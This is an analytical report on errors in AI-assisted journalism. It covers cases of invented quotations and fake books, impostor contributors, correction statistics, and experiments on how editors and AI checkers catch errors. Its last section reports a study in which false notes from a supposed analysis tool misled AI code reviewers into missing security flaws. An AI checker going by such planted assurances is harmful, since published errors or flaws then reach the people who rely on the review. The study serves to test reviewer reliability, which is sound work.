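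*The New York Times* has revealed much less about its error. In April 2026 it published an article about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, that quoted his opponent Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and saying they should resign that night. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech that the newspaper later quoted instead, he had made a milder proposal, that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians.

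The newspaper's Canada bureau chief wrote the article, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The Times corrected it on 1 May, more than two weeks after publication, and wrote that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned". It did not say who found the error or why the reporter had not checked, and it declined to comment further when CJR asked.

At *Berlingske*, the AI tool had never received the article whose quotations it was meant to summarise. Anyone who opened the old article would have spotted the invented material immediately. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said that the journalist had broken two rules, one against letting AI write articles and another requiring a person to work through its output. The breaches do not show whether the journalist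 trusted the tool, was in a hurry or did not care.

An outlet's correction can be wrong about what caused the error. When *Politiken* corrected the faulty fact box in May 2025, it blamed tests of new AI tools based on the newspaper's archive, but its editor-in-chief told the trade magazine *Journalisten* that the archive tool had not been involved.

The Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* was even less open. In January 2025 the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that its article on the best Dutch books of 2024 misdescribed the plot of his book. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and got a similar answer. When he complained, the magazine took the article down, corrected it and republished it without answering his questions about AI. It admitted using AI only after the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked.

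### Text that no editor planned to read

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, produced the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list partly with AI for King Features, which sold it to newspapers in a summer supplement called "Heat Index". Buscaglia, King Features and the newspaper could each have checked the list, but only five of its 15 books existed, according to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). Anyone who looked up two of the titles at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

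Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that Buscaglia did not double-check the AI's work, and that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing it. The Sun-Times did not review it either. Victor Lim, a vice president at the newspaper's owner, told 404 Media that the company had traditionally not reviewed inserts from King Features and, because they came from a newspaper publisher, had "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*).

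*The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the supplement on 15 May 2025 and the *Sun-Times* on 18 May. Readers noticed the fake books, and a photograph of the list spread on social media. The *Sun-Times* replaced the section in its electronic edition with an editor's note and promised not to charge subscribers for the issue, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia.

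Buscaglia knew that AI was involved and the newspaper did not, so automation bias is a more plausible explanation for his lapse than for the newspaper's. He told 404 Media, "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious" (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). But he did not say he had assumed the AI was right, and a freelancer filling a whole supplement may simply want to finish.

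Apple's iPhones summarized news alerts after outlets had sent them, so publishers could not review the summaries. An editor could approve an accurate alert and readers could still see a false version under the outlet's name. In December 2024, for example, iPhones displayed a summary of BBC alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was facing charges over the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. The BBC's editors could not have shown automation bias here, because they never saw the machine's text. Apple decided to release the feature without a review by publishers.

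### Contributors who deceived their editors

In May 2025 *Wired* published an article by a freelance journalist calling herself Margaux Blanchard. The magazine grew suspicious after an unusual request for payment and soon removed the article, which it later described as "an AI fabrication". It admitted that the piece had not received a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more senior editor, although work by first-time contributors should generally get both.

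Other outlets kept their Blanchard articles online until August. Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch*, had received a suspicious pitch from her and alerted Press Gazette, the British trade publication that keeps Tobitt's tracker. Most of her published stories named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify online. *Business Insider* and several others then removed her work, and *Business Insider* eventually withdrew 38 essays because of doubts about their authors or their truth.

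Someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams sent the editors at *Science* an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain. The editors paid attention to the original draft, which the real Williams later called "dry, clunky and badly written", and put it through several rounds of editing until they could publish it. They treated the awkward prose as a writing problem, as they might have with any contributor.

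The deception lasted about three months, until the editors saw Williams's online warnings about her impersonator. In September 2026 they removed the article and explained why in a note. They had found no specific factual errors, but two of the quotations came from other writers' published stories. The editors and the article's sources had dealt with the impostor only by email.

AI probably wrote the text, but the editors' mistake was failing to verify the contributor. They assumed that a reporter had interviewed people and could answer for the article. A general distrust of machines would not have changed that assumption unless it also made them suspect that the contributor was using AI.

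The case of "Daniel Robson" shows how such assumptions spread from one newsroom to another. Canadian outlets published this apparently invented writer more than two dozen times. Les Perreaux, the editor of the magazine *Policy Options*, accepted an article from Robson partly because other Canadian publications had already run Robson's work. Perreaux called this "a form of trust cascade". Robson's cooperation during nearly a month of editing also reassured him. Willingness to revise used to be reasonable evidence that a writer was conscientious, but it is much weaker evidence when a language model can do the revising.

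Checking the writer's identity worked much better than reading the prose. When an editor at *Türkiye Today* asked Robson for a video call, he refused. The *Ottawa Citizen* had published him three times before it insisted on verifying his identity in person, and he then broke off contact. The newspaper now requires new opinion writers to meet one of its journalists and pose for a photograph.

Signs of AI in the text can sometimes help too. The editors of *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue in June 2025 because they strongly suspected that seven commissioned articles were AI-written. They had noticed American spelling from supposedly Canadian writers and eloquent pitches followed by awkward emails. They still confirmed their suspicions partly by asking for sources, and some writers sent fake phone numbers.

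Editors can be less careful about checking an author's identity when an article comes through a familiar source. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that an operation in Iran had used ChatGPT to refine articles and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets under seven false names. The *Port St Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, received one from a think tank that regularly sent it columns. The newspaper's publisher did not verify the author because of that relationship, much as the Sun-Times had relied on King Features.

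The evidence is less certain in some newer cases. On 3 December 2026, The Martello Journal apologised in *We Got Hosed* (2026) for publishing work that it was "very confident" a contributor had generated with AI. An anonymous email had alerted the small journal three days earlier. The contributor denies the allegation, and the journal has not published their name.

### Fifteen cases by route and discoverer

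The table below gives a rough comparison based on the October 2026 version of Tobitt's tracker. It includes every case in the tracker where an outlet or journalist published false, invented or copied text after a writer had used AI, and every case where a contributor deceived editors about their identity or reporting and apparently used AI to write. The *Business Insider* essays count as part of the Blanchard case.

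The table leaves out pictures, fake experts, wrong bylines, leftover chatbot messages and publishers that invented their own authors. It also leaves out articles whose only reported fault was undisclosed or forbidden use of AI, and articles that editors stopped before publication.

A reader told *The New York Times* that a freelance critic's AI-assisted book review in the paper resembled one in *The Guardian*. In 2025, *The Guardian* and three other publications removed articles by Victoria Goldiee, another freelancer. An editor at *The Local*, a Toronto magazine, had investigated her after becoming suspicious of a pitch, and people quoted in her earlier articles told him they had never spoken to her.

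| Who found the problem | Review missed it | Rule broken or check omitted | No review planned | Origin hidden from editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists elsewhere | CNET | Vandermeersch | – | Blanchard, Goldiee, Robson |
| Person quoted, discussed or impersonated | – | *Harper's Bazaar*, Ars Technica | – | *Science* |
| Readers | – | – | *Sun-Times* | *New York Times* book review |
| The outlet's own staff | – | – | – | *Mississippi Free Press* |
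| An AI company | – | – | – | Iranian operation |
| Not stated | – | *Politiken*, *Berlingske*, *New York Times* quotation | – | – |

Some cases could reasonably go in another column. The Sun-Times did not know that AI had produced its reading list, but it would not have reviewed the list anyway. *Wired* became suspicious of Blanchard on its own, before Press Gazette investigated her.

In seven of the 15 cases, the editors did not know they were reading machine-written text, so trust in machines cannot explain why they missed it. Six others involved a broken rule or a missing check. CNET's is the only case in which a planned review clearly took place and failed. The tracker has no entry for Bloomberg's summaries or the Bee's article, so it may understate how often reviews fail, and it does not include errors that reviewers caught before publication.

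The outlet's own staff were the main discoverers in only one of the 12 cases where the discoverer is known. At the *Mississippi Free Press*, as at *Wired*, the first clue was a request for payment. The *Free Press* editor said the column itself had not seemed unusual. Shambaugh and Heerma van Voss, by contrast, needed no skill at detecting AI because they knew what they had said or written.

Of the people whose explanations appear in the tracker, only Vandermeersch said he had trusted an AI's output to be accurate. Edwards and the *Times* book reviewer admitted missing the AI's mistakes, but neither said he had assumed there were none. The tracker includes no explanation from the people who used AI for the Poilievre quotation, the *Berlingske* article or the *Politiken* fact box.

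## What correction records can and cannot prove

A published correction is the end of a chain of events. An outlet publishes an error, someone notices it, that person reports it, the outlet agrees that it was wrong, and the outlet prints a notice. An error that drops out at any step never enters the record:

corrections = errors × share noticed × share reported × share accepted × share given a notice

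Each share is a fraction of the errors left after the previous step. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 stories, and 100 at each contain an error.

| Stories | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an error | 100 | 100 |
| Someone notices | 50 | 25 |
| Someone reports it | 20 | 5 |
| The newspaper agrees | 16 | 2 |
| The newspaper prints a notice | 16 | 1 |

Newspaper A looks sixteen times as careless as Newspaper B, although the two are equally accurate and A is more open about its mistakes.

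Correction counts can rise when a newsroom looks harder for errors or makes them easier to report. After the American broadcaster NPR adopted a tougher policy on finding and correcting mistakes, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in a month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. *The New York Times* went from about one correction a day in 1982 to nine in 2004, and Slate argues that this was because the paper had made errors easier to report, by email and a free phone number.

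Whether an outlet prints a correction notice can depend on convention. In *The Times Regrets the Programmer Error*, Harris describes two errors in the AP data behind the *Times*'s results for a New York City primary. One gave a long-shot candidate a lead of about 1,000 votes in an area where precincts averaged 128. The other gave a council candidate's middle name as his first name. The *Times* printed a correction about the name but replaced the vote counts without a notice, because readers expect early returns to change. *The Sacramento Bee* also edited its Swalwell article without a notice, so a count of printed corrections would miss both changes.

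### How often newspapers correct human errors

Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, measured much of this chain at American newspapers before language models were in use. His team started with ordinary stories instead of corrections, collecting 400 locally produced news stories from each newspaper and asking one person in each story with first-hand knowledge of the events to look for errors. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) explains that the researchers sent no questionnaires until they had all 400 stories, so that reporters would not hear about the study and take more care.

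*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) covers 14 newspapers. Sources answered 68% of 4,800 questionnaires and found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories they reviewed. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl put the share at 61% when subjective errors, such as misleading emphasis, are included.

Maier then looked for corrections at ten of the newspapers. The newspapers' sources had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its faulty stories. Only about one source in ten had complained. The others often kept quiet because the error was minor or a correction seemed pointless. The 130 complaints led to four corrections.

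The newspapers may not have agreed that they were wrong. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) took 200 errors that sources claimed to have found in stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, and showed them to the reporters. The reporters disputed 78% of them. They accepted 46% of the claims about plain facts, spellings and numbers, but only 5% of those about omissions, emphasis and misquotation. Misquotation was the most common complaint in Maier's study, affecting 21% of stories, and he counted it as a factual error. Some of his 48% may therefore be disagreements about what a person said, although reporters also have a reason to deny mistakes.

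Maier's figures are the best human baseline available, but comparing them directly with AI cases can be very misleading. CNET corrected 53% of its AI-drafted stories, nearly 60 times the rate at Maier's ten newspapers, which corrected about 0.9% of the stories that sources reviewed. But sources found a factual error in 48% of those human-written stories, which is close to CNET's 53%. Much of the gap in corrections probably arose because CNET audited every story after public criticism.

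Even the 48% and the 53% measure different things, because CNET's own staff checked finance explainers, while Maier's sources judged local news about events they had taken part in. The 15 cases tabulated earlier can't provide an error rate because they exclude the AI-assisted articles that were correct. An invented quotation from a chatbot is also newsworthy in itself, so it is more likely to become public than a wrong job title in a story about a council meeting.

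### Corrections that never reach the copies

Other outlets can keep publishing an error after the original outlet has corrected it. An analysis in Poynter (2018) counted 149 AP corrections between 20 January and 19 February 2018. The AP was publishing about 2,000 stories a day, so it corrected roughly one in 400. Given Maier's results, that low rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

More than half of the 149 stories were still online elsewhere without the correction. In an earlier example, the AP reported that attackers had beaten a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death. He had survived, and the AP corrected the story six days later, but the original stayed on the websites of *The Seattle Times*, ABC News and Fox News.

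The AP's customers copy its text into their own publishing systems, so a correction at the AP does not update their versions. John Daniszewski, the AP's head of standards, said it was up to customers to make the change. Most of the sites that had copied the automated Netflix story corrected it, but that error had attracted unusual attention.

### How much news does AI write?

Turning a count of AI errors into a rate requires knowing how many AI-written articles newspapers publish. Jenna Russell of the University of Maryland and colleagues estimated that number for the summer of 2025 in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a commercial program that judges whether AI wrote a text. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram.

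Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven.

They also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found false or invented claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. This comparison is fairer than one with Maier's figures because the same people checked both groups, though the articles may have differed in topic and amount of editing. The 5% is also far below Maier's 48%, but outsiders can find only the errors they can check, while sources know what they told the reporter.

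The audit suggests that the known cases are a tiny fraction of the total. About 9,800 articles had the AI-generated label, and if 41% of them contained a false claim, roughly 4,000 faulty articles appeared in three months. Many of the errors would be too minor for a public list of AI failures, but the 15 known cases clearly can't be used to estimate the total. The audit also can't show how many of the 4,000 an editor had read.

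Detector errors affect these estimates in two ways:

share flagged = (AI share × share of AI articles caught) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

False alarms seem to matter little. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written news articles too, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be human-written. Missed articles could matter more. If Pangram catches only 80% of AI-written articles, their true share is (9.1 − 0.1) / (80 − 0.1), or about 11.3%, compared with the 9.1% flagged.

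How much AI text Pangram catches depends on how people use AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested a newer version of Pangram on summaries of academic papers. It raised no false alarms on 306 original summaries from 2013 to 2015. It missed less than 3% of the summaries that a language model had written from the full paper, but 36% of the older summaries that a model had only reworded. It missed more than 96% of the AI versions after a program designed to disguise AI text had rewritten them.

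If the same is true of news articles, 9.1% is probably too low an estimate of the share that used AI in any way. It may also be too high an estimate of the share in which AI supplied the facts, because Pangram can flag a reporter's own story after a chatbot has polished the wording.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two people who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya. If one checker finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists, the second checker has found a third of the first checker's errors. If she has also found a third of all the errors, the text contains 30, and 12 of them are on neither list.

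In general, let e be the unknown total, and let p and q be the two checkers' detection rates. They find about pe and qe errors. If they work independently, about pqe errors appear on both lists, so

(pe × qe) / pqe = e

With the numbers above, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 errors. Together the checkers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 of them, so an estimated 12 were missed by both.

With so few errors, chance strongly affects the estimate. An overlap of three would have given an estimated total of 40 errors, and an overlap of five, 24. Klazar proved that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but his guarantee is useless for a text with 30. Software engineers use related methods to estimate the number of defects left in a document, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum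 for a usable result.

The method also fails if the checkers share blind spots. Suppose the text contains another 20 errors, all invented quotations that neither checker can recognise without the source. The checkers still find 12 and 10, with four in common, and estimate 30, although the true total is 50. The problem is milder when some errors are easier to find than others. Both checkers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, as Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* warns. Testing whether checkers are independent takes at least three of them, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review that covers the same method in disease counts.

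AI checkers also miss some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader would want.

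In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), AI reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in code and documents. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of them, and 52% of the errors found were in both reviews. A rough calculation from these averages, using Pólya's formula, gives a total of about 70 errors, less than half the real number. Reviews by different models overlapped less, at 37% to 46%. A newsroom would therefore estimate its unseen errors better by using checkers who work differently from each other, such as the person quoted and an editor working from the transcript.

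### Explanations other than automation bias

Even a complete count of errors would not show why reviewers missed them. Time pressure, staff cuts, ignorance of the tool, deception and carelessness could each explain many cases, and several can apply to the same case.

Journalists' own explanations of their errors are a poor guide to the causes. In Tillinghast's study, 81% of reporters named too little time for background research as a likely cause of errors in general, but they most often blamed carelessness for the errors they admitted making. Editors mainly blamed misunderstandings between reporters and sources. Reporters at the afternoon newspaper had less than an hour to write 86% of their stories, compared with 16% at the morning newspaper, yet errors did not vary noticeably with deadline pressure. The two newspapers covered different topics, which may have hidden an effect. Still, a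 journalist who sincerely blames an error on a deadline, or on trust in AI, could be mistaken.

Staff cuts are hard to separate from AI use, because a newspaper with few editors has more reason to use AI and less capacity to check it. Many newspapers also published unedited stories before language models existed. Maier cites his colleague John Russial's survey of 155 American newspapers, in which only half always copy-edited their online stories. One article that Pangram labelled AI-generated, a history of *The Advocate-Messenger* published in that newspaper, said that it printed five days a week, when it printed two. Anyone on the staff could have corrected that from memory, so perhaps nobody read the article closely, whether or not they trusted AI.

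Ignorance is a better explanation than automation bias when a person does not know that a chatbot can invent a source. Telling them should solve much of the problem. Automation bias can persist despite a warning, as it did among Skitka's students, who had heard that their computer aid would sometimes fail.

A reporter may publish AI-written text without knowing it. Russell and colleagues examined long quotations in 30,462 articles and found 973 apparently human-written articles with at least one quotation that Pangram flagged as AI-written. A press officer, for example, may have sent the reporter a statement written by a chatbot. Pangram is less reliable on short passages, so the number is uncertain.

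Ordinary carelessness should affect human and machine drafts alike. Researchers could test this by giving the same editors drafts with equally difficult planted errors, some labelled as a colleague's work and others as a machine's, and by varying the time allowed. The results might look like these invented miss rates:

| Time allowed | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as a machine's |
|---|---|---|
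| Plenty | 20% | 35% |
| Little | 40% | 55% |

Here, time pressure adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate whether the draft is labeled as human or machine-written, and the machine label adds 15. The remaining 20% would reflect carelessness or errors that are hard to find. If the two columns were equal, the editors' view of machines would not be causing the misses.

To distinguish automation bias from ignorance of the tool's error rate, the researchers would also need to ask editors how often they expect the tool to be wrong, and record whether they open the source. An editor who expects no errors may only need better information. It would be much stronger evidence of automation bias if an editor expected an error in one draft out of ten and had time to check, but still opened the source less often for a machine's draft than for a colleague's.

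## Tests of ways to make reviewers check

Under the checking rule, a reviewer checks a claim when p × d × L is greater than k, so a publisher can try to increase checking by changing any of the four. Warnings raise the reviewer's estimate of how often the tool is wrong (p). Accountability and bonuses raise what the reviewer loses by missing an error (L). Highlights and source links can make a check quicker (k) or more likely to succeed (d).

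Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but mainly on students and paid online workers. None seems to have had a proper trial with professional news editors. The closest evidence comes from the translators who worked with highlighted text and the pilots whom researchers held accountable.

### Accountability and warnings

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result among 52 undergraduates, who identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

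Holding people accountable has helped less when they may already feel responsible. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they did this with professional pilots. In a hiring experiment described in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help either. Showing them ratings of each applicant on several factors instead of one overall score did help, perhaps because a single score leaves little to check.

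Warnings have had mixed results too. Telling Skitka's students that they must check the computer's instructions made no reliable difference compared with telling them that they could. Explaining the two kinds of automation error reduced commission errors, but not omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to look at the gauges, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the computer has missed. A warning may therefore help editors question false sentences more than it helps them notice that important facts are missing.

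### A large test of pay, effort and attitudes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several influences at once on 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

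They varied three things at random:

- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called one wrong.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The quality of the first three figures made no meaningful difference to later performance. This counts against the idea that reviewers become careful if they encounter a few errors first, although people who didn't notice the early errors couldn't have learned from them. The bonus made no meaningful difference either.

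Participants who had to supply corrections flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, which could do harm in a newsroom, where a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest asking one group to flag errors and another to correct them.

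Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Among the roughly 44% of participants who had completed a survey of these attitudes a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured people who objected readily. If only 2% had been wrong, most of their objections could have been false alarms. The result therefore only weakly supports choosing sceptics to review a tool that is usually right.

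People who spent longer on the task were also more accurate after adjustment for other factors, although the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Differences by sex, age and ethnicity were mixed. For example, men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger participants.

Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. A reviewer who doesn't know the rules may miss such an error even when checking carefully. Because the experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, it can't show how many of the missed errors the AI caused.

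### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

An editor who forms a view before reading the AI's answer can compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this idea by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three kinds of forced reflection worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows how often participants correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

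| Questions | No AI | AI answer and explanation at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced reflection led people to follow fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions (48%, down from 64%). But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forced reflection may have led people to reject some correct suggestions too.

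People also found the system more complex when it forced them to reflect. The benefit was clearest among those who enjoy demanding mental work, and the gain among the others was not statistically significant. An editor who dislikes checking might therefore benefit least.

Editors can't easily form their own version of an article before reading the AI's. They could list the main facts in the source before opening an AI summary of it, but this would take much of the time the summary was meant to save.

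### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations of an AI's answers often fail to make people more careful, and sometimes lead them to accept more of those answers, whether right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this happens when checking the explanation is about as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

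Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones people accepted a smaller share of wrong suggestions. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

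People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues was much weaker. A participant with a 10% chance of winning £0.75 could expect 7.5 pence for the whole task. Some of the errors in that experiment were also too hard to find even with extra effort.

The maze explanations were unusually helpful because they exposed every mistake. A language model's explanation of an invented quotation may contain no error as obvious as a route through a wall, and may just give the editor another fluent paragraph to check.

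### Highlights and source links

Highlights can direct an editor to the sentences most likely to be wrong. In an experiment by Sarti and colleagues, translators with highlights corrected more of the planted errors. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested several ways of marking doubtful sentences. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers that could contain up to two planted errors. They could open the documents and had five minutes for each set of three questions.

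| Marks on the AI's answer | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of marking helped, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful, although the written explanations added no measurable benefit. A newsroom that chose its software based on editors' preferences could therefore pay for features that don't help them. In a separate exploratory test, participants were less accurate when the marks were deliberately wrong.

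The marks came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones (3.8%). If errors were rare, though, most of its flags would be false alarms. In 1,000 sentences with 10 errors, it would flag all 10 and about 38 sound ones. Only about one flag in five would be right, and the editor might start ignoring the flags.

Source links should make checking easier by taking the editor straight to the evidence. *HoT* (2025) reports a test in which 63 students each checked ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Highlights that tied each answer to facts in the question made checking faster but also made the students more likely to accept wrong answers. The paper estimates that accuracy would still improve over a whole set of questions, presumably because most of the answers were right. An editor whose job is to catch wrong answers could do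 worse with the highlights.

A link shows where a claim supposedly comes from, but the source may say something else. The gain in speed could come from looking at the link instead of reading the source. A fair test for editors would include some claims that the linked source does not support.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security routinely uses seeded errors. Software inserts a fictional image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener a message saying that the image was a test if they flagged it, or that they missed it if they didn't. This measures the screener's detection rate, gives them feedback they don't get from ordinary bags, and makes threats seem less rare. Beck and colleagues suggest placing similar test items throughout a review task, not just at the beginning.

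A newsroom could do the same with machine-written articles. Suppose it plants 40 errors and an editor finds 26:

detection rate = 26 / 40 = 65%

standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

The true rate is probably within about two standard errors of the estimate, or between 50% and 80%. That range is too wide to show that one editor is slightly better than another. With 400 planted errors and the same success rate, it would narrow to about 60–70%.

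The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the editor found 13 real errors in the same articles, the estimated total is 13 / 0.65, or 20, so about seven remain. Given the uncertainty in the rate, the number could be from about three to 13.

Planting errors might also improve detection by making errors more common. In the experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, volunteers who could not correct their answers missed 31% of targets at 2% prevalence and 19% at 10%. To raise its error rate from 2% to 10%, a newsroom with 20 faulty articles in 1,000 would have to plant errors in another 80. If editors responded as the volunteers did, they would miss about four real errors instead of six. The newsroom would also have to keep all 80 planted errors from reaching readers.

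All of these estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to ensure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* by type. Most involved a single wrong word or number, which a program can imitate by swapping one term for another. But 30 (13%) were wrong phrases that a simple swap could not reproduce.

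Human errors are also a poor model for machine errors. About a fifth of the *Nikkei* corrections concerned a wrong unit, a figure with the wrong number of digits, or a Japanese character that sounds like the right one. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such mistake among 620 false answers in two collections of AI errors. A newsroom that planted typical human slips in AI text could therefore be testing how well editors find errors that the AI rarely makes. It would do better to save the AI's actual mistakes, including omissions, and plant those in other articles.

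### A second AI as checker

An AI checker doesn't get bored, and it can read every article. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it has to compare the text with. Iwamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to find wrong words in *Nikkei* articles without giving it any sources. It achieved an F1 score of 52% on planted errors. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged words that are really wrong, with recall, another name for the detection rate:

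F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 52% could mean that precision and recall are both 52%, or that precision is 40% and recall is 75%. More than nine in ten of the test texts contained an error, so precision would probably be lower in an ordinary newspaper. GPT-5 had the source documents when it got much better results in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 also wrote the text it was checking and the documents were artificial.

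The value of a second checker also depends on whether it catches the errors that the editor misses:

share missed by both = editor's miss rate × checker's miss rate on the errors the editor missed

Suppose that the editor catches 65% of errors and the AI catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, 14% of errors (0.35 × 0.40) get past both, so together they catch 86%. But if the AI catches only 30% of the errors that the editor misses, 24.5% (0.35 × 0.70) get past both, and together they catch 75.5%. If the AI catches only errors that the editor would have found anyway, the combined rate stays at 65% and the AI adds only speed.

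An editor and an AI are likely to miss the same errors when those errors are hard for everyone. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, for example, every AI system missed the same seven deletions. Using one model to check another of the same kind adds a further risk, because both may rate the same false sentence as plausible. The editor may also check less carefully when an AI is helping. If this lowered the editor's detection rate from 65% to 40%, the pair would miss 24% of errors even if their mistakes were independent.

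AI checkers can also rely too much on another tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations on paired versions of computer code, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They added notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis program, including false claims that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

The false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Missing a flaw because of a false assurance resembles a commission error by a human reviewer. A newsroom could cause the same problem by telling its second AI that an article's quotations have already been verified.

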